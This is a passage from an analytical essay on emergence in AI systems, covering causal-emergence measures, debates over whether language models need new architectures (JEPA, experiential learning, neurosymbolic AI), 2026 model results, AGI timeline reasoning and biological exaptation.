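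On this view, compression counts towards emergence only if the system builds a compressed internal representation and that representation affects its output. Its proponents give the example of a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal picture of the board, although they note that this picture may be a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

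A novel basis is a small set of building blocks that a system discovers and can combine to represent a much larger body of data, much as a screen mixes red, green and blue to show millions of colours. In one model of vision, the connections between cells adjust to pass on as much information as possible, and the cells become filters that compare the brightness of a spot with its surroundings. These filters can be combined to describe many different images.

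Generalization, the last condition, means that what a system acquires for one task also works on a different one. The brain, for example, also uses groups of neurons organised as maps of space to process non-spatial information. Krakauer and colleagues cite evidence that language models trained on text can extrapolate the behaviour of mathematical systems that change over time, with no extra training. They are cautious about most such claims, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data and so can't rule out memorised examples.

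The list is fairly loose. In their conclusion, Krakauer and colleagues require only one or more of the conditions, and some are easy to meet. Fitting a straight line to a thousand points compresses them into two numbers that can be used to predict new points, which seems to satisfy the third condition, but few people would call the line emergent. The conditions are probably more useful as a guide to where to look inside a network than as a pass-or-fail test.

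### Knowledge out and knowledge in

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed this property and no process selected for it. It comes from a large number of silicon and oxygen atoms bonding under pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex structure comes out of simple parts that follow simple rules. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb structured information from an already complex environment.

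Emergence is harder to establish in knowledge-in systems such as trained neural networks. The atoms in a crystal are nearly identical, so a large-scale pattern must come from the way they interact. But training adjusts each weight in a network individually, so it could in principle build the large-scale pattern piece by piece. In the extreme case, a model would have an internal counterpart for every detail of its environment, without summarising any of them. That model would perform superbly with no coarse-graining, so good performance is weak evidence that a model coarse-grains.

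Something can still emerge in a knowledge-in system, which absorbs knowledge from outside. Evolution shaped each bird in a flock to keep its distance from its neighbours, match their direction and stay near them. The flock as a whole then avoids obstacles, and an observer can describe its movement without describing each bird. A person who learns arithmetic at school also absorbs knowledge from outside, so if this ruled out emergence in language models, it would rule it out in people too. But researchers studying a knowledge-in system have to examine the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

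Krakauer and colleagues suggest that text might be a more or less complete description of the world, a record of how people think, or a kind of programming language. If it is a programming language, people have in effect been programming the model without meaning to. Krakauer and colleagues do not claim to know which is right, but the more of the world that language already contains, the less surprising it is that a model trained on language can deal with the world, and the weaker the case for emergence.

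### Programs that lack one piece

A program missing its final control loop fails until somebody adds the loop, and then it works. Krakauer and colleagues use this example to argue that a discontinuous improvement does not make an ability emergent.

The XOR network shows that a small change can be enough to complete a capability. Suppose the hidden units already compute OR and NAND, but the output unit has a bias of −0.5 instead of −1.5. The network then outputs 1 for every input and gets two of the four cases right. If training gradually lowers the bias, the score stays at 50% until the bias reaches −1, when it jumps to 100%. Most of the useful organisation was in place before the jump, which only marks when the network was completed. The short description "OR and NAND, joined by AND" does become true only at that moment, but an observer would have to look at the units to know it, because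 a network that worked in another way could produce the same jump.

Krakauer and colleagues say that no theory yet predicts which tasks language models can master just by getting larger ("more is more") and which require a qualitative change in internal structure ("more is different"). The number of possible cases gives a rough guide. There are a million ways to pair two numbers between 0 and 999, so a large network could conceivably store all the sums. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10²⁰ pairs, far too many to store, but a procedure that adds digits and carries works equally well for short and long numbers. By contrast, learning the capitals of more countries mostly takes more storage. Where the number of cases grows much faster than any network could, a model that succeeds reliably must be using something more compact than a list of answers.

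### Measuring emergence

If emergence depends on a better high-level description, it would help to have a number for how good a description is. The neuroscientist Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses effective information, which measures how much setting a system's current state determines about its next one. An experimenter, or a simulation, puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records what follows. Then

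EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all n starting states. (Terms with pᵢⱼ = 0 count as zero.) A light switch that reliably controls a bulb has an effective information of 1 bit. A dial with 256 settings that reliably produces 256 levels of brightness has 8 bits.

Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves at random to one of those three, and from D it always stays there.

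| Current state | Next A | Next B | Next C | Next D | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |

The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits. If we merge A, B and C into one state, the system has two states and each always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher because it leaves out the randomness. Hoel calls this causal emergence. In his eight-state version, the detailed description scores about 0.54 bits and the coarse one again scores 1. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this field, treats statistical mechanics as a typical case, since molecular collisions look random while the laws of thermodynamics are dependable.

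The coarse description's advantage depends on the weights given to the states, meaning how often the trials put the system into each one. In the four-state example, the trials put the system into D a quarter of the time under the detailed description and half the time under the coarse one. If we use a quarter for both, both descriptions score 0.81 bits. If we use half for both (and divide the rest equally among A, B and C), both score 1 bit. So a different choice of trials produces the same gain as merging the states.

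*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports a related criticism from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that effective information is not higher at the large scale if the calculation uses the frequencies with which states actually occur. The paper replies that other measures of causation do show an advantage for the large scale under those frequencies. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson also doubts that the basic idea is radical, because even the most orthodox reductionist wants higher-level descriptions to make predictions. Krakauer and colleagues could agree, since their definition requires only that such a description exists and predicts well.

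Later versions of the theory are meant to repair the measure. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes a requirement that the large-scale states also predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. A strict version of that rule would reject the merged state in the example, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges the criticism about weighting and adds that the original theory picked out only one best scale, though brains and computers seem to work at several. His new version measures how likely a cause is to produce its effect and how unlikely the effect would be without it. For example, the room's temperature is necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact positions of the room's molecules are not, since many other arrangements would give the same reading. The theory then counts what each scale adds.

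Measures like these are easiest to apply to small systems whose states can be listed. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, applied a different measure to a network during training. The network had 500 units with fixed random connections, which fed a trained layer of ten units, and it had to predict the next point in the path of a chaotic system. Rajpal and Goodman took the information that the trained layer's state carried about its next state and subtracted the information that each of the 500 units individually carried about that next state, with a correction for overlap between pairs of units. A positive result would indicate emergence.

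The prediction error fell throughout training, while the emergence measure fell until about the tenth pass through the data and then rose. When Rajpal and Goodman shuffled the targets in time, leaving no temporal pattern to learn, the measure dipped in the same way but did not recover. This supports the claim that a network can change internally without the change being visible in its performance curve. However, the measure stayed below zero even in the normal runs, because with 500 units the subtraction counts shared information many times over. The experiment therefore shows the direction of the change, but not that the network passed the test for emergence.

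They also trained the layer on top of fixed units with 100 different settings and measured how independent its representation was of those settings. On a scale where 1 means no detectable dependence, the score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96, with much of the rise coming early. With shuffled targets it still reached about 0.85. This counts against treating screening off alone as the sign of a new capability, because the layer became less sensitive to the details beneath it even when there was no temporal pattern to learn.

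### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that people use "emergence" as though it were an explanation. Taken literally, he says, the usual definition covers everything larger than a quark. Someone who learns that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" can make no new predictions and has no model of how it works to examine. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with an older word such as "magic", and checking whether any meaning is lost. He accepts saying that one thing "emerges from" another if a specific model follows, as when chemistry is said to arise from the interactions of atoms according to quantum electrodynamics.

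Much of this applies to the use of "emergence" in machine learning. Calling three-digit addition an emergent ability of GPT-3 means that small models couldn't do it, large models could, and nobody predicted it, but doesn't explain why the large models could.

Krakauer and colleagues could reply that, on their definition, "emergent" is a claim about the inside of a system, and that the claim can be false. It is false of a giant table of stored sums. A researcher who says that addition emerged has to name the internal variables the system uses to add. Those variables explain the ability, and calling it "emergent" only asserts that they exist. This is close to the use that Yudkowsky allows. *Emergence Spirals*, a forum reply to his essay, also tries to defend the word by proposing more quantifiable measures.

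The reply works less well when Krakauer and colleagues turn to the mind. They call intelligence "a consummate emergent property", which is almost the sentence Yudkowsky complained about. They also claim that intelligence uses coarse-grained ideas efficiently and on many different problems. Most of the testable content of that claim concerns efficiency rather than emergence.

### Capability and intelligence

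A calculator is very capable. It has long outperformed people at arithmetic, and it contains efficient methods such as the Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a sum of simpler terms. But it can't detect a resemblance between two of its methods or modify one of them to do a new job. Krakauer and colleagues say this is why nobody calls it intelligent. In their view, a gifted mathematician is typically good at analogies but rather poor at calculation, and is not a vast collection of calculators.

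They describe the difference as doing "more with less" instead of "more with more". Their example of "more with less" is the inverse-square law, a single idea that covers gravity, electrostatics and sound. They think language models have at best shown emergent capability. Developers have trained these models against many benchmarks with a huge number of parameters, and no evolutionary process has selected them for efficiency. Models have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, but by this definition even those proofs would count only as capability until someone showed that the reasoning was economical.

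Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that this standard would exclude most human thinking. Much of his evidence concerns how rarely people use analogies. In a classic experiment, participants had to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody pointed out its relevance, only 3 of 15 found the solution.

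Human expertise is often narrow too. Kilov cites findings that expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes, and that chess experts largely lose their superior memory for positions when the pieces are placed at random. In 1998 Garry Kasparov only drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, because each player now had a computer to calculate tactics. Kilov concludes that experts mostly do "more with more", building up a large stock of specialised responses. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also accept an "archipelago" of millions of specialised AI modules as a general intelligence.

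The tumour experiment may support Krakauer and colleagues more than Kilov allows. In other versions, when the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, between 76% and 100% produced at least a partial solution. A short instruction was enough for most people to apply an analogy they were bad at noticing on their own, which is the kind of low-effort reconfiguration that Krakauer and colleagues admire. Kilov also accepts that discoveries like the inverse-square law are cases of doing more with less. Still, his consistency argument is good. If human experts rely on a large stock of patterns, a model's reliance on one can't by itself show that the model is unintelligent.

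The case for including efficiency in the definition is strong when the system economises on examples and instructions, and much weaker when it economises on energy or parameters. If an engineer halved a model's electricity use without changing any of its answers, few people would say it had become more intelligent. But a system that needs only two examples to learn can handle situations in which only two are available, which is a difference in function. Counting efficiency in learning also gives some protection against being fooled by a list of memorised answers, since a list doesn't help with a problem that isn't on it.

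The number of parameters can be misleading. Berti and colleagues describe work from 2026 that compressed models to about a tenth of their original size with almost no loss of performance. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model scored 55 on a set of science questions, against 45 for a model that used similar memory but had been small from the start. So the ability did not need all the space the model had during training. But a model a tenth of the size is still an enormous set of numbers, not the short, readable description that Krakauer and colleagues want.

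They count a finding from Anthropic as evidence against language models. Researchers there traced how a model produces its answers and found massive complexity even in simple cases. Only an overwhelmingly large diagram of causes seemed to describe the mechanism faithfully. This is real evidence, but it depends on the tools used, because there might be a shorter description that nobody has found.

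Some evidence does support this view. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models had to continue patterns such as ABA or ABB with new words. Some attention heads in the early layers converted words into abstract roles, heads in the middle layers predicted the next role, and later heads retrieved the word that filled it. A simple decoder could identify the roles with more than 98% accuracy, even for words it had not seen. The same three stages appeared in models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. Four smaller GPT-2 models lacked robust versions of the first stage and did poorly on the task. These findings come close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, a few variables that explain success regardless of the words involved, though the study covered only three kinds of reasoning task.

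A more direct test would use Krakauer and colleagues' own example of human understanding. In the experiments they cite, monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols by trial and error, and groups of neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, came to represent which set was in force. When an experimenter explained the task in words, people formed the same neural arrangement within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. Language models do change their behaviour after a sentence of instruction, so a researcher could look for the corresponding internal change. It would count strongly in favour of emergent intelligence if one sentence produced the same compact arrangement that otherwise took long training, and the model could then use it on unfamiliar problems. It would count against emergent intelligence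 if the model followed the instruction only for wordings and problems close to its training data.

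## The view that AI needs newly designed architectures

Krakauer and colleagues judge language models by how efficiently they learn. Several prominent researchers make a stronger claim. They think scaling will never make these models learn as well as people do, because of how developers build and train them. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants AI to predict the world in abstract terms. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Rich Sutton want it to learn from its own experience instead of human text. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

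The proposals include changes to a network's wiring, which is architecture in the narrow sense, but also to what developers train the network to predict, where its data come from and what other software it works with.

### How much experience and energy learning takes

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares a teenage driver with a robotaxi. A learner in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation.

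That comparison is unfair to Waymo, whose total includes the miles its cars drove after they were good enough to carry passengers. The learner has also spent 16 years seeing and moving, or about 93,000 waking hours. If we count all those hours as training, the gap shrinks to roughly 70-fold, which is still large. It would shrink further if we could count what evolution contributed.

The energy gap is also large. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses some 2,800 kilowatt-hours in 16 years. Training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if its hardware performed a trillion operations per joule, which is a generous assumption, training would have used about 700,000 kilowatt-hours, 250 times as much as the brain. But developers can run many copies of a model after training it once, while every brain has to learn for itself.

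Language models also normally stop learning after training. Developers freeze their weights, so what a model picks up from a prompt doesn't last. Training the model further on each day's events risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. People have this problem much less, and can learn to drive without forgetting how to cook.

### LeCun: predict representations, not pixels

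LeCun's case for new architectures starts from the limits of prediction. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he explains that nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video, and that many details in a frame don't follow from anything that came before. Scientists handle such problems by choosing a representation that leaves out what they can't predict. This is coarse-graining, so LeCun is in effect asking for a network whose training pushes it towards the kind of description that Krakauer and colleagues look for.

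LeCun also thinks AI needs a world model, which takes the current state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system with a world model can try out actions internally and search for a sequence that reaches a goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. He says a pure language model doesn't do this kind of search. Some systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best, but he regards this as a very primitive form of search.

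His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that LeCun helped to develop at Meta and that learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The first stage of its training works like this:

1. The software cuts a video into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels across, and removes some of them.
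2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into lists of numbers, which are the representation.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these lists and the positions of the missing blocks. It predicts the representation of each missing block, but not its pixels.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete video and supplies the target.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference between prediction and target.

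In symbols, training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

over the missing blocks. Here y is the full video, x is the video with blocks removed, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, Δ marks the missing positions and Ē is the second copy of the encoder. The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences.

If the position of every leaf on a tree is unpredictable, including it in the representation makes prediction harder, so the encoder can reduce prediction error by leaving it out. But prediction would also become trivial if the encoder produced the same numbers for every video, a failure LeCun calls collapse. To prevent this, training never adjusts the second copy of the encoder directly, but sets its weights to a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights.

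In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor also received the arm's movements and learned to predict the representation of the next frame. To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the goal. The software samples 800 possible actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps those whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's. It then samples again around those actions, for ten rounds in all. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

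The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Each figure below is the average of ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
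| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot movements, while V-JEPA 2's planner had learned from about 23,000. The team also tested Cosmos, which plans by generating video, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

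These are good results from little robot data, though people helped. The team tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one, and the pick-and-place tasks required photographs of two intermediate steps. The systems being compared also differ in much more than whether they predict pixels. Better evidence on that point comes from a study described in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models. The review reports that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct its input, is what makes its internal representations informative about actions.

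Newer versions have improved quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports higher success rates than earlier JEPA planners, up from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps, with planning 32.3 times faster. JEPA Dots shows how a designer's choice of wiring can matter. If a robot picks up a red cup, the result should be the same whether someone asked for the red cup or the blue one. When a network mixes the instruction into its picture of the scene, the instruction can distort the prediction. JEPA Dots therefore blocks the connections that would carry the instruction to the part that predicts results. According to a Chinese news report, *智澄AI联合清华、斯坦福发布世界模型，参数仅3910万* (凤凰网, 2026), it succeeded in 84.9% of attempts at 40 simulated tasks with only 39.1 million parameters, while a rival with about 240 million scored 82.8%. But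 it had trained on these tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new situations.

JEPA is less of a break with current practice than LeCun's criticism of language models might suggest. V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both transformers, and they benefit from scale. More data, a larger encoder, longer training and higher resolution together raised its average score on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%. It also learns from much more data than a child does, since its million hours of video are more than ten times the waking life of a 16-year-old. The 62 hours of robot video are closer to how people learn, where long observation reduces the practice needed.

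LeCun left Meta to pursue the idea at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs' launch statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), says that generative approaches do not work well on unpredictable sensor data. World Labs, a competitor, is pursuing a generative approach. Its *Atlas* (2026) announces a transformer that generates images and up to a minute of video, keeps scenes consistent in three dimensions and improves with more training computation. However, LeCun's objection mostly concerns whether such models can correctly predict what happens when, for example, a robot pushes a table, which a convincing picture of a room does not show.

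### Silver and Sutton: learn from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, attribute the limits of current models to their training data. They say that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human text that could still improve a strong model, and that this text can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. They also argue that if models are rewarded for answers that people think are good, they can't discover strategies that those people fail to appreciate.

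They want an agent to learn from one long stream of experience and to receive rewards from its environment. For instance, a health assistant would learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They point out that a machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through animism, and that only contact with the world would have corrected it.

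Silver and Sutton's main evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, which Silver worked on at DeepMind, discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases a computer could run the environment quickly and score the result exactly. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier systems of this kind never progressed from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect that language models' ability to act on computers will help newer systems do so.

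Silver is now testing the purest version of the idea through his company, Ineffable Intelligence. It wants to build what its investor Sequoia Capital calls a "superlearner", which would acquire everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs without human data. The company has no product yet, though *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports a valuation of $5 billion.

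In 2025, Silver and Sutton thought that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was a strong enough foundation. Sutton has since become more critical. When he founded the company Oak Lab in July 2026, he wrote that deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His criticism is compatible with *The Bitter Lesson*, which left room for better ways of learning.

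His proposed design is called Oak. According to the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, every component learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to each error. In principle, weights that hold settled knowledge could stay almost still while others change quickly, which should reduce forgetting. The system also builds its own abstractions, starting by constructing a feature of its experience and setting itself a subtask based on that feature.

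In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and says language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He wants agents to learn constantly because the world is far more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that needs updating. That seems right, but it doesn't show that Oak will provide continual learning. According to the National University of Singapore's NUS News, Sutton himself thinks that most reinforcement learning algorithms still can't learn continually and that superintelligent agents will take several decades.

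### Marcus and Cao: symbols that can change

A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit rules and concepts. The rule "x + 0 = x" holds for every number, including ones the system has never encountered, and a person can read or correct it. Early AI relied on such rules, but it was brittle because people had to write them all. Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine rules with neural networks. Marcus has long argued for combining deep learning with other methods.

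Cao told Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net. More data and parameters make the mesh finer, "but it's still a net", and some holes always remain. He believes the human mind keeps revising a graph of concepts, and that this may be how people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model can recombine what it has stored, but its weights and architecture are fixed. He therefore wants to join the language model to a symbolic procedure whose concepts can change after training.

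In an early demonstration by his company, Unreasonable Labs, someone asked its platform for a printable sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The platform proposed a layered lattice like the scales of a butterfly's wing. Two of the news site's journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced something similar. Scientists had published papers on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration didn't require a new concept.

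There is better evidence that symbols can save computation. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built without a neural network. It tackles ARC-AGI-2, a test of fluid reasoning, by searching for short programs that account for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with a leading neural system, it scored 31.53% on a competition leaderboard, which Case and Danger say is better than either managed alone. They don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI, and the program's low score on its own would be weak support for doing so. But the combined result shows that a hand-designed structure can still contribute something that a neural network lacks.

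### What language models did in 2026

Some of these criticisms were predictions, and results from 2026 bear on them. In June, Sutton argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

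A month earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI withdrew three of them, which contained a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven.

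It's hard to maintain after this that language models can't discover anything. Sutton could reply that a proof checker did the evaluating in Alpöge's case, but that would still mean a language model with a proof checker can make discoveries without replacing the network. The results support his and Silver's emphasis on experience, since trial and error on problems with checkable answers has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning. They also count against discarding human text, which is still the source of most of these models' knowledge.

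Cao's claim partly survives. Proving an old conjecture is different from inventing a concept as fertile as entropy, and he could say that the proof recombined existing mathematics. If so, recombination can achieve much more than the image of a net with holes suggests. A long formal proof is also a symbolic structure in which later steps can use each new definition, and the model can build it without changing any weights. That is fairly close to the hybrid Cao wants, with the symbols in the surrounding system.

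The claim that language models have no physical competence has weakened too. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report on a talk LeCun gave in September 2026, sums up his message as "AI will never master the physical world through language and tokens alone". *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. That is far more than a model with no grasp of the physical world could manage, though it is well short of reliable, and a simulation leaves out much of the noise that LeCun worries about.

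The mathematics and robot tests leave the critics' case about as strong as it was before on two points. They do not show that language models can learn from little data, because these models had trained on far more text than any mathematician could read. They also did not require a model to keep a new skill in its weights for months without losing old ones.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

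Critics say language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if the critics are right, AGI is not necessarily far off, contrary to what many people conclude.

He first asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. The transformer dates from 2017 and modern deep learning, on his timeline, from 2010. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By this reasoning, the next advance as big as the transformer is nine years away, and one as big as deep learning is sixteen. He gives a 25% chance that the first takes only three years, and the same chance that the second takes only five.

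These numbers fit the usual formula, in which the probability of waiting more than t further years is T/(T + t). The formula also covers longer waits, which Alexander leaves out.

| Chance that the advance has arrived | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

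Lindy's law leaves a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years even for the smaller advance, so it is not the "useful upper bound" Alexander calls it. It also contains no information about AI. For any gap between two discoveries, the median forecast is too early during the first half of the gap and too late during the second. Alexander's timeline lists no advances between 1967 and 2010. Someone using the rule in 1976 would have expected the next advance in 1985, 25 years too soon, and someone using it in 2000 would have expected it in 2033.

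The result also depends on how big the missing idea is, and LeCun, Sutton and Cao disagree about that. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so the missing step might be smaller than the introduction of the transformer in 2017 if LeCun is right, though it could be larger if Sutton is. The next big advance also might not be the one that AGI needs.

Still, Alexander only has to show that a new paradigm might well arrive within a few years, and the critics' arguments don't rule that out. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

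Second, Alexander argues that a new paradigm would probably continue the existing trend. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist. If language models stopped improving, the laboratories would try the alternatives they already know about and continue from there.

This works best for a paradigm that mainly needs computation. World models also need data that nobody has collected at the necessary scale, such as first-person video of everyday tasks. Some startups are paying people to wear cameras while they cook. Oliver Cameron, who runs a world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose versions are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". An agent that learns from the real world also has to wait for results, and a trial of a new exercise plan, for example, takes weeks however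 many chips are available.

Language models might themselves shorten the search for new architectures. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, points out that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning directly, because a sufficiently capable model could invent a solution. He doubts this will happen soon, since he expects language models to have trouble producing ideas outside the paradigm they came from.

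## The view that old structure can take on new functions

In many cases in biology and engineering, a system gained a function by using a structure that already existed for another reason. These cases are counterexamples to the view of LeCun, Sutton and Cao, who all expect new capabilities to need something new in the design.

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) named this phenomenon in *Exaptation*. They define an adaptation as a feature that natural selection built for the role it now plays. An exaptation is also useful now, but selection built it for a different role, or it arose for no role at all. The two differ in their history, so nobody can tell them apart just by observing what the feature does.

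Gould and Vrba's best-known example is feathers. On a common account, which they use as an illustration without claiming it is correct, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, and only later helped them fly. The African black heron also uses its wings to fish. It stands in shallow water and spreads them forward like an umbrella, so that it can see fish in the shade. Its wings and feathers seem no different from those of close relatives that don't hunt this way. But the behaviour appears to have a genetic basis, so Gould and Vrba count the changes in the heron's nerves and muscles as adaptations for fishing.

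Some exaptations had no earlier use. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the animal pass through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of an egg, also have unfused skulls, and he concluded that the gaps between the bones came from the way skulls grow.

### Measuring how common reuse is

Examples alone cannot show how often new functions arise this way, so Barve and Wagner (2013) studied simulated metabolic networks in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*. A metabolic network is the set of chemical reactions that turns food into the substances a cell needs. Chemists know of more than 5,000 such reactions, and each organism uses only a fraction of them.

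Barve and Wagner started from the metabolic network of the bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly swapped one of its reactions for a randomly chosen known reaction. They allowed a swap only if the network could still make all 63 essential building blocks of the cell with glucose as its only carbon source. They made 500 networks this way, each with 5,000 swaps according to Quanta Magazine (2013). Then they calculated whether each network could also live on any of 49 other carbon sources, which had played no part in the selection.

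Of the 500 networks, 96% could sustain life on at least one other source, and more than a third could do so on six or more. The average number of other sources was 4.86. This average varied widely when Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure with each of the other sources as the required one. It was 9.75 for networks selected for acetate and only 0.27 for networks selected for adenosine.

This is partly because a cell breaks down its food through a chain of intermediate compounds. If a new food is one of these compounds, the network already contains the rest of the chain. Networks were more likely to work on food sources a few reactions away from the one they had been selected for, though the correlation was loose (−0.42) because metabolism contains many alternative routes. Networks with more reactions also had more of these unselected abilities. This gives some support to the scale view,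 since a larger system may have more abilities it was not selected for.

The calculation assumes that the cell can get each nutrient through its membrane. A real cell with the right reactions but no suitable transporter would starve, so it would need new structure elsewhere before it could use its latent ability. But Barve and Wagner cite a laboratory case in which cells could use such an ability. Researchers evolved the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* to grow better on the sugar xylose, and the resulting strains could use another sugar, arabinose, just as efficiently, although their ancestors could not use it at all.

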